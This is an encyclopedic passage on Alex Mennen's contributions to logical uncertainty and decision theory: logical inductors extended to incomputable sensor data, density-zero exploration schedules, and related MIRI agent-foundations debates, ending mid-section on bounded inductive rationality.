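# Alex Mennen's work on logical uncertainty and decision theory

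## The research programme and Mennen's part in it

Alex Mennen has written about logical uncertainty and decision theory on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Most of these writings are short technical posts and comments on two questions. The first is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute. The second is how it should choose an action when other parts of the world, including other agents, depend on its own reasoning. Both questions belong to agent foundations, MIRI's name for mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason, decide and model itself.

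Mennen's main contributions are:

- *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (so spelled), a 2012 post on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Mennen's version values what happens in the world and not the agent's observations, so as to remove the incentive to tamper with its own inputs.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, a 2013 contest between programs that received each other's source code.
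- A post that extends logical inductors, a method of pricing mathematical sentences that MIRI researchers published in September 2016, to data that no program can compute.
- *Density zero exploration*, which also builds on logical induction and describes a schedule for random exploration that fades to zero. Mennen credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and claims only the writing.
- Comments on an open problem about fixed points, which arises when agents take other agents as input.

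Mennen also argued in other people's threads. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* mentions a disagreement with Mennen over AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on the programs it considers. AIXItl gives zero probability to any universe that needs a program longer than a fixed length, and the disagreement was about whether this does the agent real harm.

### What MIRI's agenda asked for

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), gives MIRI's fullest explanation of why it cares about such questions. Their argument starts from the limits of testing. In a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm tasked with making an oscillator turned a circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts of the board that seemed relevant would never have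 produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected systems smarter than their designers to find far stranger ones, so that good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. They wanted a formal account of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and eventually of why a practical design solves it.

Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model for what such an account might do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible games. Nobody can build the full tree, but the description gave programmers the concepts to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for general intelligence. They conceded that applications often come before theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. They also restricted themselves to problems that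 researchers could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was neglecting, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems. The work had to be useful for building aligned systems in particular, rather than capable systems in general. They thought decision theory and logical uncertainty were two of the topics that met these criteria.

### Logical uncertainty

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces logical uncertainty with the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines this digit, so anyone who knows the definition has, in one sense, all the relevant information. But no feasible calculation can reach the digit, and a sensible person who had to bet on it would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth.

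Standard probability theory does not allow this answer. It assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis under consideration, which would put probability 1 on the correct digit from the start. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box that contains an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory covers a reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box, but not one who knows exactly which machine is there and still cannot work out where the ball will go. An agent that plans is usually in the second situation, since predicting the effects of a plan or the output of a piece of software nearly always takes more computation than the agent has available.

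The agenda narrows the problem to assigning probabilities to sentences of formal logic and divides it into two parts, the first of which concerns consistency. In the literature, a coherent assignment of probabilities corresponds to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which gives every sentence a truth value. A reasoner with limited time cannot fully check consistency, but it can keep each assignment of truth values until it finds a contradiction.

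The second part is the choice of a prior, the probabilities from which the reasoner begins. The axioms of arithmetic leave some sentences undecided, so many complete theories extend them, and the prior has to spread probability over these theories in some reasonable way. Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with attractive properties in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no computation can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein judged the computable alternatives unsatisfactory too, and said that nobody yet knew which properties a good logical prior should have, or which of them it could have at once. MIRI proposed logical inductors as its own answer two years later, and Mennen's later posts start from them.

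### Logical counterfactuals

The agenda's decision theory problem is to find a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and returns the best action available to that agent. The obvious method is to list the actions, work out what would happen after each one, and pick the one with the best result. This is difficult because a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To evaluate the others, the agent needs a logical counterfactual, an account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not actually give.

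Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a perfect copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Neither player can physically affect the other, so an agent that reasons causally treats its copy's move as fixed. It defects because defecting gets it 1 more whichever move the copy makes. Both players then get 1. But identical programs must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better.

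This is easy to state for exact copies, but it is harder to say what else counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or might match the agent's choice only 98 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for how much supposing "this agent cooperates" should change what one assumes about other algorithms. They thought this mattered in practice because real agents will meet others who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of them. They also thought that causal reasoning seemed good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, and that such a system could systematically act badly even if its goals were sound.

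Logical uncertainty also arises in decision theory, because an agent that asks what its own algorithm or another one will output is uncertain about a mathematical fact. Soares and Fallenstein therefore thought that a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals would need to be based on a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Updateless and proof-based decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looks best given its prior, before it observes anything. The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, an agent that updates on this fact refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. An agent that follows UDT pays,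 because before the toss the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while the policy of refusing was worth nothing.

The case becomes harder if the predictor uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of the coin. The "prior standpoint" is then a state of ignorance about mathematics, and the agent has to decide how much mathematics to treat as unknown. Soares and Fallenstein mentioned UDT only briefly, saying that it systematically outperforms causal decision theory and that its insights pointed to several tractable open problems.

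Proof-based decision theory is a family of models in which an agent chooses by searching for proofs about what follows from its actions. For example, an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note looks for proofs of statements such as "if the agent takes the ten, it ends up with ten dollars", and takes the note with the highest proven payoff. The models are exact enough to prove theorems about, which is one of their attractions. Their weakness, again, is how they treat actions the agent doesn't take. In classical logic, an implication with a false premise counts as true. If the agent is going to take the five, then "if the agent takes the ten, it ends up with nothing" is true, and an agent that found a proof of this too early would take the five because of it.

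Proof search gave better results in games between programs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) studied a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein cite this line of work as showing that some programs can cooperate robustly, based on what they prove about their opponent, without being exploitable. Entrants' programs played the same kind of game in Mennen's tournament.

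### The forum and the workshops

MIRI set up the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for technical discussion of these problems. Contributors had to state their ideas concisely and precisely, but did not have to be professional mathematicians. The forum suited work in progress. Contributors could use a post to fix one definition or write up a colleague's unpublished idea, and Mennen did both. The forum later became part of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that shares posts with LessWrong, and Mennen's forum posts are now on LessWrong.

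The other channel was a series of small workshops, mostly in Berkeley. The first one listed on MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lasted a week in November 2012, with four participants listed: Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Several later workshops dealt directly with Mennen's subjects. In April 2013 participants improved on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire and produced the paper on robust cooperation between programs. That September a group that included Wei Dai made some progress on formalising UDT, and in August 2016 another group focused on decision theory and the formal construction of logical counterfactuals.

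Mennen was not among the four in 2012, and MIRI names Mennen as a participant in only one workshop, the second Workshop on Approaches in AI Alignment, on 20–22 July 2018. This weekend workshop covered conceptual foundations and open problems in AI safety for research interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Mennen was one of seven participants from MIRI's side. For four workshops in the summer of 2016, MIRI lists only institutions, so the list doesn't show whether Mennen attended. As far as the public record shows, Mennen was publishing on these subjects about five years before attending a MIRI workshop.

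### The dispute over agent foundations

Researchers and onlookers still disagree about whether work of this kind helps with AI. Alex_Altair (2025) defends it in *Agent foundations*, a LessWrong post that describes the field as not really mathematics and not really science. Agent foundations researchers care whether their axioms match anything real, which mathematicians need not do. Scientists test theories against observation, but Alex_Altair finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to this field. The powerful artificial agents it is concerned with do not exist yet. Alex_Altair thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents but do not understand it. The post compares this to computability theory, much of which people could work out without further experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine.

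An anonymous commenter, a self-described outsider to AI safety, replied to Alex_Altair that only experiments can show whether a mathematical framework describes anything. For every model that captures a complex system, a great many similar-looking ones fail, and people overrate elegant mathematics because they hear only of the cases that later proved useful. The commenter thinks researchers have plenty to test, since humans are partly agent-like and existing AI models allow cheap, repeated experiments. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter sees little reason to trust it on the first powerful systems. How far those systems will behave like agents at all is also an empirical question.

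A second commenter, aysja, took the defenders' side and listed concepts that came from reasoning before experiment, among them Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them hard and discarded the mistaken versions. That reply is fair for relativity but less convincing for Turing machines, since Turing's results about what machines cannot compute are theorems and did not depend on experiment. The critic also objected that computation may be unusual in having such a clean formal theory, and that comparing agency to it assumes agency has one too. Proofs about idealised agents cannot settle that question, because they hold whether or not real systems resemble the ideal.

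## Logical induction with data that no program can compute

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is MIRI's proposal for reasoning about unproved mathematics. It treats probabilities as prices in an imagined market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If shares in Goldbach's conjecture cost 75 cents on some day, the reasoner behind the market gives the conjecture a probability of 75 per cent that day. The reasoner has to buy and sell at the listed prices, so anyone who spots a bad price can profit from it.

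A deductive process supplies the market with a growing list of established sentences, adding a finite number each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give high prices to these sentences long before the process lists them. The original definition requires the deductive process to be computable, meaning that some program can produce the list for any given day. Mennen's post removes this requirement.

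### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and produces a trading strategy, which is a rule for turning the history of prices, including that day's, into orders. Suppose the orders are to buy three shares of A at 40 cents each and sell two shares of B at 30 cents each. The trader pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. Its net position is worth exactly that much at that day's prices, so it can gain only if prices move or the deductive process releases something relevant. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its strategy grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

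Strategies must also be continuous, so that a small change in prices produces only a small change in orders. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price would trade no matter what the price was. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must place no order at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

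Now suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the sentence first appears on the deductive process's list on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might be worthless, as far as the list shows. On day 10 it has ten shares, which cost $5 and are worth $10. After that it gains another 50 cents every day. It never risked losing more than $4.50, and its profit grows without limit.

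Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploitation. On each day, they value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the sentences released so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

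A trader can profit even from sentences that are never settled. For example, the axioms may prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each spends $5. Once the process releases "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every computable deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Oscar Cunningham outlined the construction in a comment on Yuan's introduction to the paper. The algorithm simulates the efficient traders and combines them into one large trader, which can exploit any market that one of them can exploit. Since strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the large trader does not want to trade. The algorithm finds and lists these prices. The large trader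 then makes no money, so none of the efficient traders can exploit the market. The method is far too slow to use, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting.

### Why the prices become coherent

The laws of probability follow from the criterion, although it does not mention them, because any lasting violation would give some trader a repeatable profit. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making more than 20 cents each time, without predicting when the swings would come. The price of every sentence must therefore converge to a limit.

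The limits must also fit together. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could start buying once the process had released the theorem, and make 10 cents on every share. Or suppose the process has shown that A and B cannot both be true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 40 for B and 60 for "A or B". A trader can sell one share each of A and B for 70 cents and buy "A or B" for 60. Whatever the truth turns out to be, the shares cancel and the trader keeps 10 cents. Haim Gaifman had shown in 1964 that conditions of this kind are enough to give a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, so the limiting prices are coherent. (These traders jump between buying and selling, so the full proofs replace them with continuous versions.)

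Abram Demski's 2012 algorithm was already coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues see the main advantage of logical inductors in how soon their prices become reasonable. Their example is a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes rapidly longer to run on larger inputs. No single proof covers every input. Running the program on a given input n proves that the output is one of the three, though this may take an enormous time. Even so, the price a logical inductor gives this claim about input n on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the price kept dropping well below $1, a trader could buy the claims at the low price and wait for them to be proved.

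### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman also proposed that as a reasoner sees more and more instances of a statement of the form "for every x, ...", its probability for the general statement should approach 1. Logical inductors do not meet this condition, and the same program is an example. The inductor becomes nearly certain of each separate claim about the program's output, but the general claim is true and unprovable, so the axioms neither prove nor refute it (assuming they prove only truths). Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's probability for such an undecided sentence stays away from both 0 and 1, even in the limit.

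No improvement to the algorithm would fix this, because no computable method that is coherent in the limit can meet the condition. Will Sawin, who worked on the question with Demski, proved a theorem about meeting just part of it. The theorem applies to any coherent distribution over the statements of arithmetic that some computation can approximate. If such a distribution gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "for every x, x has property P", where a program can check whether a given x has the property, then it gives probability 0 to some true statement of the next degree of complexity, "for every x there is a y such that ...". Logical inductors don't give probability 0 to any true statement, so they give some true statements of the simpler form a probability below 1.

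A participant in a LessWrong thread asked whether Sawin's theorem was a special case of one that Gaifman and Marc Snir had published in 1982, and reported that Mennen had looked into it and thought it probably was not. One reply agreed, on the grounds that the distributions in the 1982 paper are certain about the truth value of every statement in a base language that can express arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a distribution, whereas Sawin's theorem is about distributions that a computation can approach.

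### Why the original traders need a computable process

Garrabrant and colleagues considered only logical uncertainty and set aside uncertainty about events in the world, such as the result of an unseen coin toss. A computable deductive process cannot supply a genuinely random sequence of coin tosses, or sensor readings that no program could generate.

Mennen's post on this problem, *Logical Induction with incomputable sequences*, is dated 17 August 2017 on LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* page. Mennen traces the restriction to the original definition of a trader, under which traders receive the day number and the prices but not the output of the deductive process.

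This matters little when the process is computable, because a trader can contain a copy of the program that generates the list and run it. No program generates the results of coin tosses, so a trader cannot do the same for them. Suppose the process reveals one toss a day, and the market leaves each toss at 50 cents for a week after the result is out. Anyone who had seen the result could buy or sell and make 50 cents a share without risk. A trader of the original kind cannot learn the result until the market corrects the price, when it is too late to profit. Under the original definition, such a market could therefore escape exploitation even though its prices were always a week out of date.

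### Mennen's change to the definition

Mennen fixes this by letting a trader compute its strategy for day n from both the day number and the output of the deductive process on day n − 1. The strategy has the same form as before and still depends continuously on prices up to day n. The trader's running time must now be polynomial in n plus the total length of the sentences received, instead of in n alone.

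A trader needs the extra time to read its input, but that time also makes some traders much more powerful. In the standard example, the number of theorems with proofs of at most n characters grows exponentially with n, so a trader may now use an amount of time exponential in n. Every trader that was efficient before is still efficient, and the market also has to withstand many new ones, so the revised criterion is more demanding than the original for ordinary arithmetic. This fits the spirit of the framework, since Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is not tied to one notion of efficiency and that a stricter one would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

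Mennen's example is a sensor that produces a stream of bits. The language gets a new predicate S, where S(n) is true exactly when the nth bit is 1. If the first three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the deductive process outputs S(1) on day 1, "not S(2)" on day 2 and S(3) on day 3. It can also output consequences of these sentences, such as that at least two of the first three bits are 1. A trader preparing its strategy for day 4 has access to the first three bits and can bet on the fourth.

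The data can also arrive faster over time. Mennen lets the process reveal bits f(n) to f(n+1) − 1 on day n, where f is an increasing function. If f(n) = n², day 1 brings bits 1 to 3, day 2 brings bits 4 to 8, and day 3 brings bits 9 to 15.

In either case the sensor's bits determine everything else the process outputs. Mennen therefore suggests that traders might as well receive only the bits and work out any consequences themselves. With one bit a day, this largely undoes the increase in the traders' power. A trader on day n has only n − 1 bits to read, so a limit based on the length of its input is again just a polynomial in n.

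For example, suppose that each bit has an 80 per cent chance of matching the one before it, but the market prices every new bit at 50 cents. A trader can buy S(n) after a 1 and sell it after a 0, for an average gain of 30 cents a share. If it stakes only a small fraction of its funds each time, it limits its possible losses, and its winnings almost certainly grow without limit. A market that meets the revised criterion must therefore learn the pattern. The original traders could have used this strategy only if they could already read the previous bit from the prices.

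The Gaifman condition fails for sensors too. If every bit is 1, the sequence is computable and the original theorems apply. The inductor's probability that the next bit is 1 approaches 1, but its probability that every bit is 1 stays below 1 even in the limit, because no finite number of readings can prove it.

### What Mennen leaves to the reader

The post gives a definition and an example but does not prove a theorem. Mennen writes that the definition of exploitation would change "in the natural way" and that a natural modification of the algorithm satisfies the new criterion, but spells out neither.

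Under the new definition, a trader exploits the market if, when it is run on the sentences that the process actually released, the total value of its holdings is bounded below but not above, as before. This definition does not settle whether a market must resist exploitation on one particular stream of data or on every stream it might receive. The original theorem allows a different inductor for each deductive process, but an agent with a sensor does not know its data in advance, so it needs a single procedure that works on all streams.

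Mennen's statement about the algorithm is very likely right. The construction combines traders and looks for prices at which the combination does not trade, and neither step seems to depend on whether the day's sentences come from a program or a sensor. Other results in the original paper would need more checking. Yuan explains that logical inductors can reason about themselves because they are computable, which lets the formal language describe how they set their prices. A market that reads random bits is computable only with those bits as an input, so a description of its prices would have to refer to S, and someone would have to recheck the proofs about self-knowledge.

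### Other ways to include observations

Garrabrant and colleagues already handled observations by conditioning on them. One can add S to the language without any axioms about it, then condition the inductor's probabilities on the bits seen so far. Two results support this approach. An inductor conditioned on a new axiom is still an inductor, relative to a deductive process that includes the axiom. And in the limit of unlimited computing time, logical inductors do better than the universal semimeasure, Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of predicting sequences, which no program can compute. But the first result assumes that the enlarged process is still computable, and the second covers only the limit. Mennen's criterion applies to prices while the data is still coming in, and tests them against traders that see the same data.

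Vanessa Kosoy posted *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* in January 2017, seven months before Mennen's post. Mennen notes a similarity to a section of a paper by Kosoy, but says that Kosoy's version uses a continuous setting, does not deal with computability and no longer aims to predict theorems. Later introductions also treat predicting observations and predicting theorems as parallel. Mark Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, which LessWrong's *Logical Induction* page dates to June 2021, compares an inductor that learns from observations, such as a video feed, with one that learns from a deductive process. Mennen's version uses one market for both, so it can price Goldbach's conjecture, the next sensor reading, and the output of a long calculation that takes that reading as input.

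## How often an agent should try actions it thinks are bad

The simplest way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to take the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that an agent built this way can make an obvious mistake forever. The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking a random action to see what happens. *Density zero exploration*, a post in which Mennen wrote up an idea of Garrabrant's, deals with how often the agent should explore.

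### Why a wrong estimate can last

Garrabrant's example is a repeated choice between five dollars, with a payoff of 0.5, and ten dollars, with a payoff of 1. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 conditional on taking the five and about 0 conditional on taking the ten. The agent then takes the five. The estimate for the five was accurate and the estimate for the ten was not tested, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

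The trader's bets on the ten are void if the agent doesn't take it. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that a trader can build such conditional bets from ordinary shares. For example, if the conditional estimate is 0.02, the trader sells one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets 1" and spends the proceeds on 0.02 shares of "the agent takes the ten". If the agent takes the five, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the ten, the trader loses 98 cents. Another commenter suggested funding traders to bet on every action, so that the market would always give each action some minimum probability. Eisenstat replied that this would not help, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten.

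Eisenstat also thought this case had an easier solution, because the agent can prove what each note pays, and a market that respected such proofs would not get the payoffs wrong. The difficulty is serious when the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. Researchers assume a rich trader as the worst case because the actual dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse.

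### Exploration in place of counterfactuals

With a theory of logical counterfactuals, the agent could work out what would follow from taking the ten. Exploration gives it data instead. Garrabrant's exploring agent takes any action if the market's probability that it will do so (the action's price) falls below a small threshold ε. The trader now loses money whenever the agent tries the ten, and the agent ends up taking the ten on all but at most a fraction ε of steps.

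This works only if an action has the same consequences when the agent explores as when it chooses deliberately. Garrabrant gives an example where the consequences differ. The payoff is (A + 100q)/1000, where A is the amount the agent takes and q is the market's probability that it will take the five. An agent that reliably took the five would get 0.105 a round, and one that reliably took the ten would get 0.01. But the market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so exploring does not affect q. For any given q, taking the ten yields 0.005 more than taking the five, so the agent learns to take the ten and misses the larger reward.

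Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns UDT, which chooses a policy before making any observations. In his example, the agent knows a random bit that a powerful predictor does not. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. Taking the five on 0 and the ten on 1 is worth 0.0575 on average, while always taking the ten is worth 0.01. An exploring agent still learns to take the ten every time, because the bonus is unavailable when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. UDT would choose the better policy, but a logical inductor has no fixed prior to return to, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine the two. The example also needs traders that can read random bits. Garrabrant remarked that changing the definition to allow this was not a problem, and four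 months later Mennen's post on incomputable sequences described such a change.

Contributors to MIRI's forum ran into a related difficulty with an algorithm for Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. An agent that is nearly certain it will take only the closed box may treat taking both as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. If an inconsistent predictor would fill the closed box regardless, the expected payoff conditional on taking both is close to $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. The algorithm's designer wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something more like a counterfactual, but had no coherent way to define it.

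### Two demands on the rate

In the post, Mennen sets these problems aside and considers how the chance of exploring should change over an infinite sequence of decisions. The expected total number of explorations must be infinite, so that a trader who keeps betting against a good action eventually runs out of money. The chance of exploring on step n must also tend to zero as n grows, so that the agent loses less and less value by exploring.

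| Chance of exploring on step n | Expected explorations in 1,000 steps | Expected explorations in 1,000,000 steps | Chance on step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 14.4 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1/2^n | just under 1 | just under 1 | about 10^-301 |

A fixed rate meets the first demand but not the second, since the agent never gets closer to optimal behaviour. At a rate of 1/2^n, the agent explores only once on average over the infinite sequence and has a 29 per cent chance of never exploring, and a rich enough trader can afford that much exploration. The rate 1/n meets both demands, because it tends to zero while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, though very slowly.

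Even so, an exploration rate of 1/n can fail if some steps matter more than others. Suppose the steps that matter most are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A trader can bet against the good action on only these steps. The chances of exploring on them are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. After step 1,024, the chance that the agent will ever again explore on a power of 2 is less than one in a thousand. The agent could choose wrongly on every one of these important steps, though its average performance over all steps would hardly suffer because powers of 2 become so rare.

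### Giving every set of steps its own share

The post therefore strengthens the first demand. Total exploration must now be infinite on every infinite set of steps that an efficient program can pick out. The argument is that traders are efficient programs, so they cannot pick out any other sets.

To achieve this, the agent needs a computable probability distribution p that gives positive weight to every efficiently computable set X of steps. It can get one by spreading probability over the programs that provably run in polynomial time. The agent explores on step n with probability equal to the sum of p(X)/k over all sets X that contain n, where n is the kth member of X. It therefore explores on the kth member of any such set with probability at least p(X)/k.

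Suppose p gives weight 1/2 to the set of all steps and 1/4 to the set of powers of 2 from 2 upwards. Step 1,024 is the 1,024th member of the first set and the tenth member of the second, so the first set adds about 0.05 per cent (1/2 × 1/1,024) to the chance of exploring there and the second adds 2.5 per cent (1/4 × 1/10). On step 1,023, which is not a power of 2, the second set adds nothing. Over all the powers of 2, the expected number of explorations is at least 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite. The same holds for any other infinite set, with its own weight in place of 1/4.

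The total rate still tends to zero, though this is less obvious because infinitely many sets contribute to it. The proof splits the sets into two groups. To get the rate below 1 per cent, it first chooses finitely many sets whose weights add up to at least 99.5 per cent. No set can contribute more than its weight, so the remaining sets together never add more than 0.5 per cent. Each chosen set contributes its weight divided by k, or nothing on steps outside it. Once every chosen set has had 200 members (or has run out, if it is finite), their combined contribution is also below 0.5 per cent. The same argument works for any target above zero. However, it gives no useful bound on how long this takes, since even the set of powers of 2 doesn't reach its 200th member until about step 10^60.

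The agent also has to do more computation than the traders. If a trader could efficiently calculate the total rate, it could wait for a step on which the rate was below 1/2, then a later step on which it was below 1/4, then one below 1/8, and so on, and bet only on those steps. The expected number of explorations on those steps would be less than 1. But the steps would form an efficiently computable set, and the schedule guarantees infinite exploration on every such set, so no efficient program can calculate the rate.

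A later comment on LessWrong describes how traders could defeat an agent with a simpler rule, which explores whenever an action's price falls below 1/n. Three traders act together on a very sparse set of days. One holds down the conditional estimate for the good action. Another keeps that action's price just above 1/n so that the agent doesn't explore, and the third keeps the estimate for the bad action slightly higher than the estimate for the good one. The traders' losses stay bounded, and the agent never takes the good action on those days.

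Mennen's argument omits the fact that traders also see prices, which may carry information that no efficient program could compute on its own. The follow-up post *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* broadens the requirement to cover any selection of days that a trader can generate from prices.

### When the agent learns late whether it explored

An agent with an independent source of randomness will, with probability 1, explore infinitely often on each of these sets, whatever the market does. An agent that explores when a price falls below a threshold needs a different proof, and the follow-up post describes a problem with the obvious proof. If such an agent explored only finitely often on some set, while the market priced exploration on the kth member at about 1/k, a trader could sell one share in "the agent explores" each time. The trader would collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... dollars,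 a total that grows without limit, and pay out only finitely often. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the agent must explore infinitely often.

That reasoning fails if the trader learns late whether the agent explored. After 1,000 sales with no results, the trader has collected about $7.50 and might owe $1,000. Its possible losses are unbounded, so its profits do not count as exploitation. It could wait for each result before selling again, but if the waits are so long that it sells only on members 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it never collects more than $2.

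An update to *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* withdraws most of this worry. The argument only requires that the agent reliably finds out in good time on some recognisable subset of the steps. Infinite exploration on the subset then implies infinite exploration on the whole set. Mennen's schedule fits this answer well, because a subset that an efficient program can recognise has its own weight. The prices on the subset's members are at least that weight times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a trader who sells only on the subset can again collect an unlimited amount.

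### Actions that cannot be undone

Mennen concedes that a vanishing exploration rate is enough only if actions' effects are short-term. If one action would destroy all value forever, the agent must never take it, which contradicts the demand for infinite exploration. Slowing the exploration down does not solve this. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/n at each step n from step 2 onwards, and exploring always means taking the fatal action. Its chance of surviving through step N is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (N−1)/N, which equals 1/N, or one in a thousand after 1,000 steps.

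*Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemical post, makes this its main argument against exploration steps. Its examples of actions an agent should not try are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting its own source code with random bits. The post argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by exploring and does not expect a trap. Hutter's AIXI already works this way, but logical inductor decision theory cannot represent the trade-off because it scores each round separately. However, AIXI can also get stuck like the five-dollar agent if its prior gives high probability to ending up in a hell whenever it departs from a particular sequence of actions. The post's preferred remedy is for the agent to defer to a human early on, whenever it suspects a trap.

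One commenter objected that an agent would learn mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents, which it could simulate, so few agents would explore fatally. The reply was that the standard formulation still has each agent explore infinitely often. Another commenter questioned the idea of a trap. If one action leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and another with probability 50 per cent, and both otherwise lead to hell, the first is the better gamble. It looks like a trap only to someone who treats each possible outcome as a separate world in which the agent ought to succeed. This commenter thought designers should aim for an agent that is optimal by their own current beliefs, since none could be sure of avoiding every trap. That seems right as a standard for a good decision, but it doesn't support random exploration, which sometimes takes the worse gamble.

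### The troll bridge

In the troll bridge problem, an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step, and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing will cross only when it explores. Every crossing it observes ends in an explosion, so it concludes that crossing is worth 0 and stays on its side, although a deliberate crossing would have been safe. Mennen's schedule makes no difference, because more exploration only produces more misleading evidence.

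*Musings on Exploration* dismisses the troll bridge problem as unfair because the troll targets the randomised trials an agent uses to learn about causes. The post describes similar trolls for most standard ways of balancing exploration against reward. It originally made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true. After a commenter objected that this is random too, the reply conceded that a troll could target a variant of it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats the troll bridge as a real and concerning problem, even though it concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. An agent that does not cross is acting on accurate conditional expectations and still does badly.

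*Musings on Exploration* also raises a problem that arises even without a troll. A conditional estimate divides by the probability of the condition, so errors grow as the agent takes the action less often. An error of 0.001 before the division becomes 0.1 if the agent takes the action 1 per cent of the time, and 1 if it takes it 0.1 per cent of the time. The problem gets steadily worse if the exploration rate tends to zero.

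### Testing promises instead of exploring at random

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use neither conditional expectations nor random exploration. Their agent chooses an action in each round and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward.

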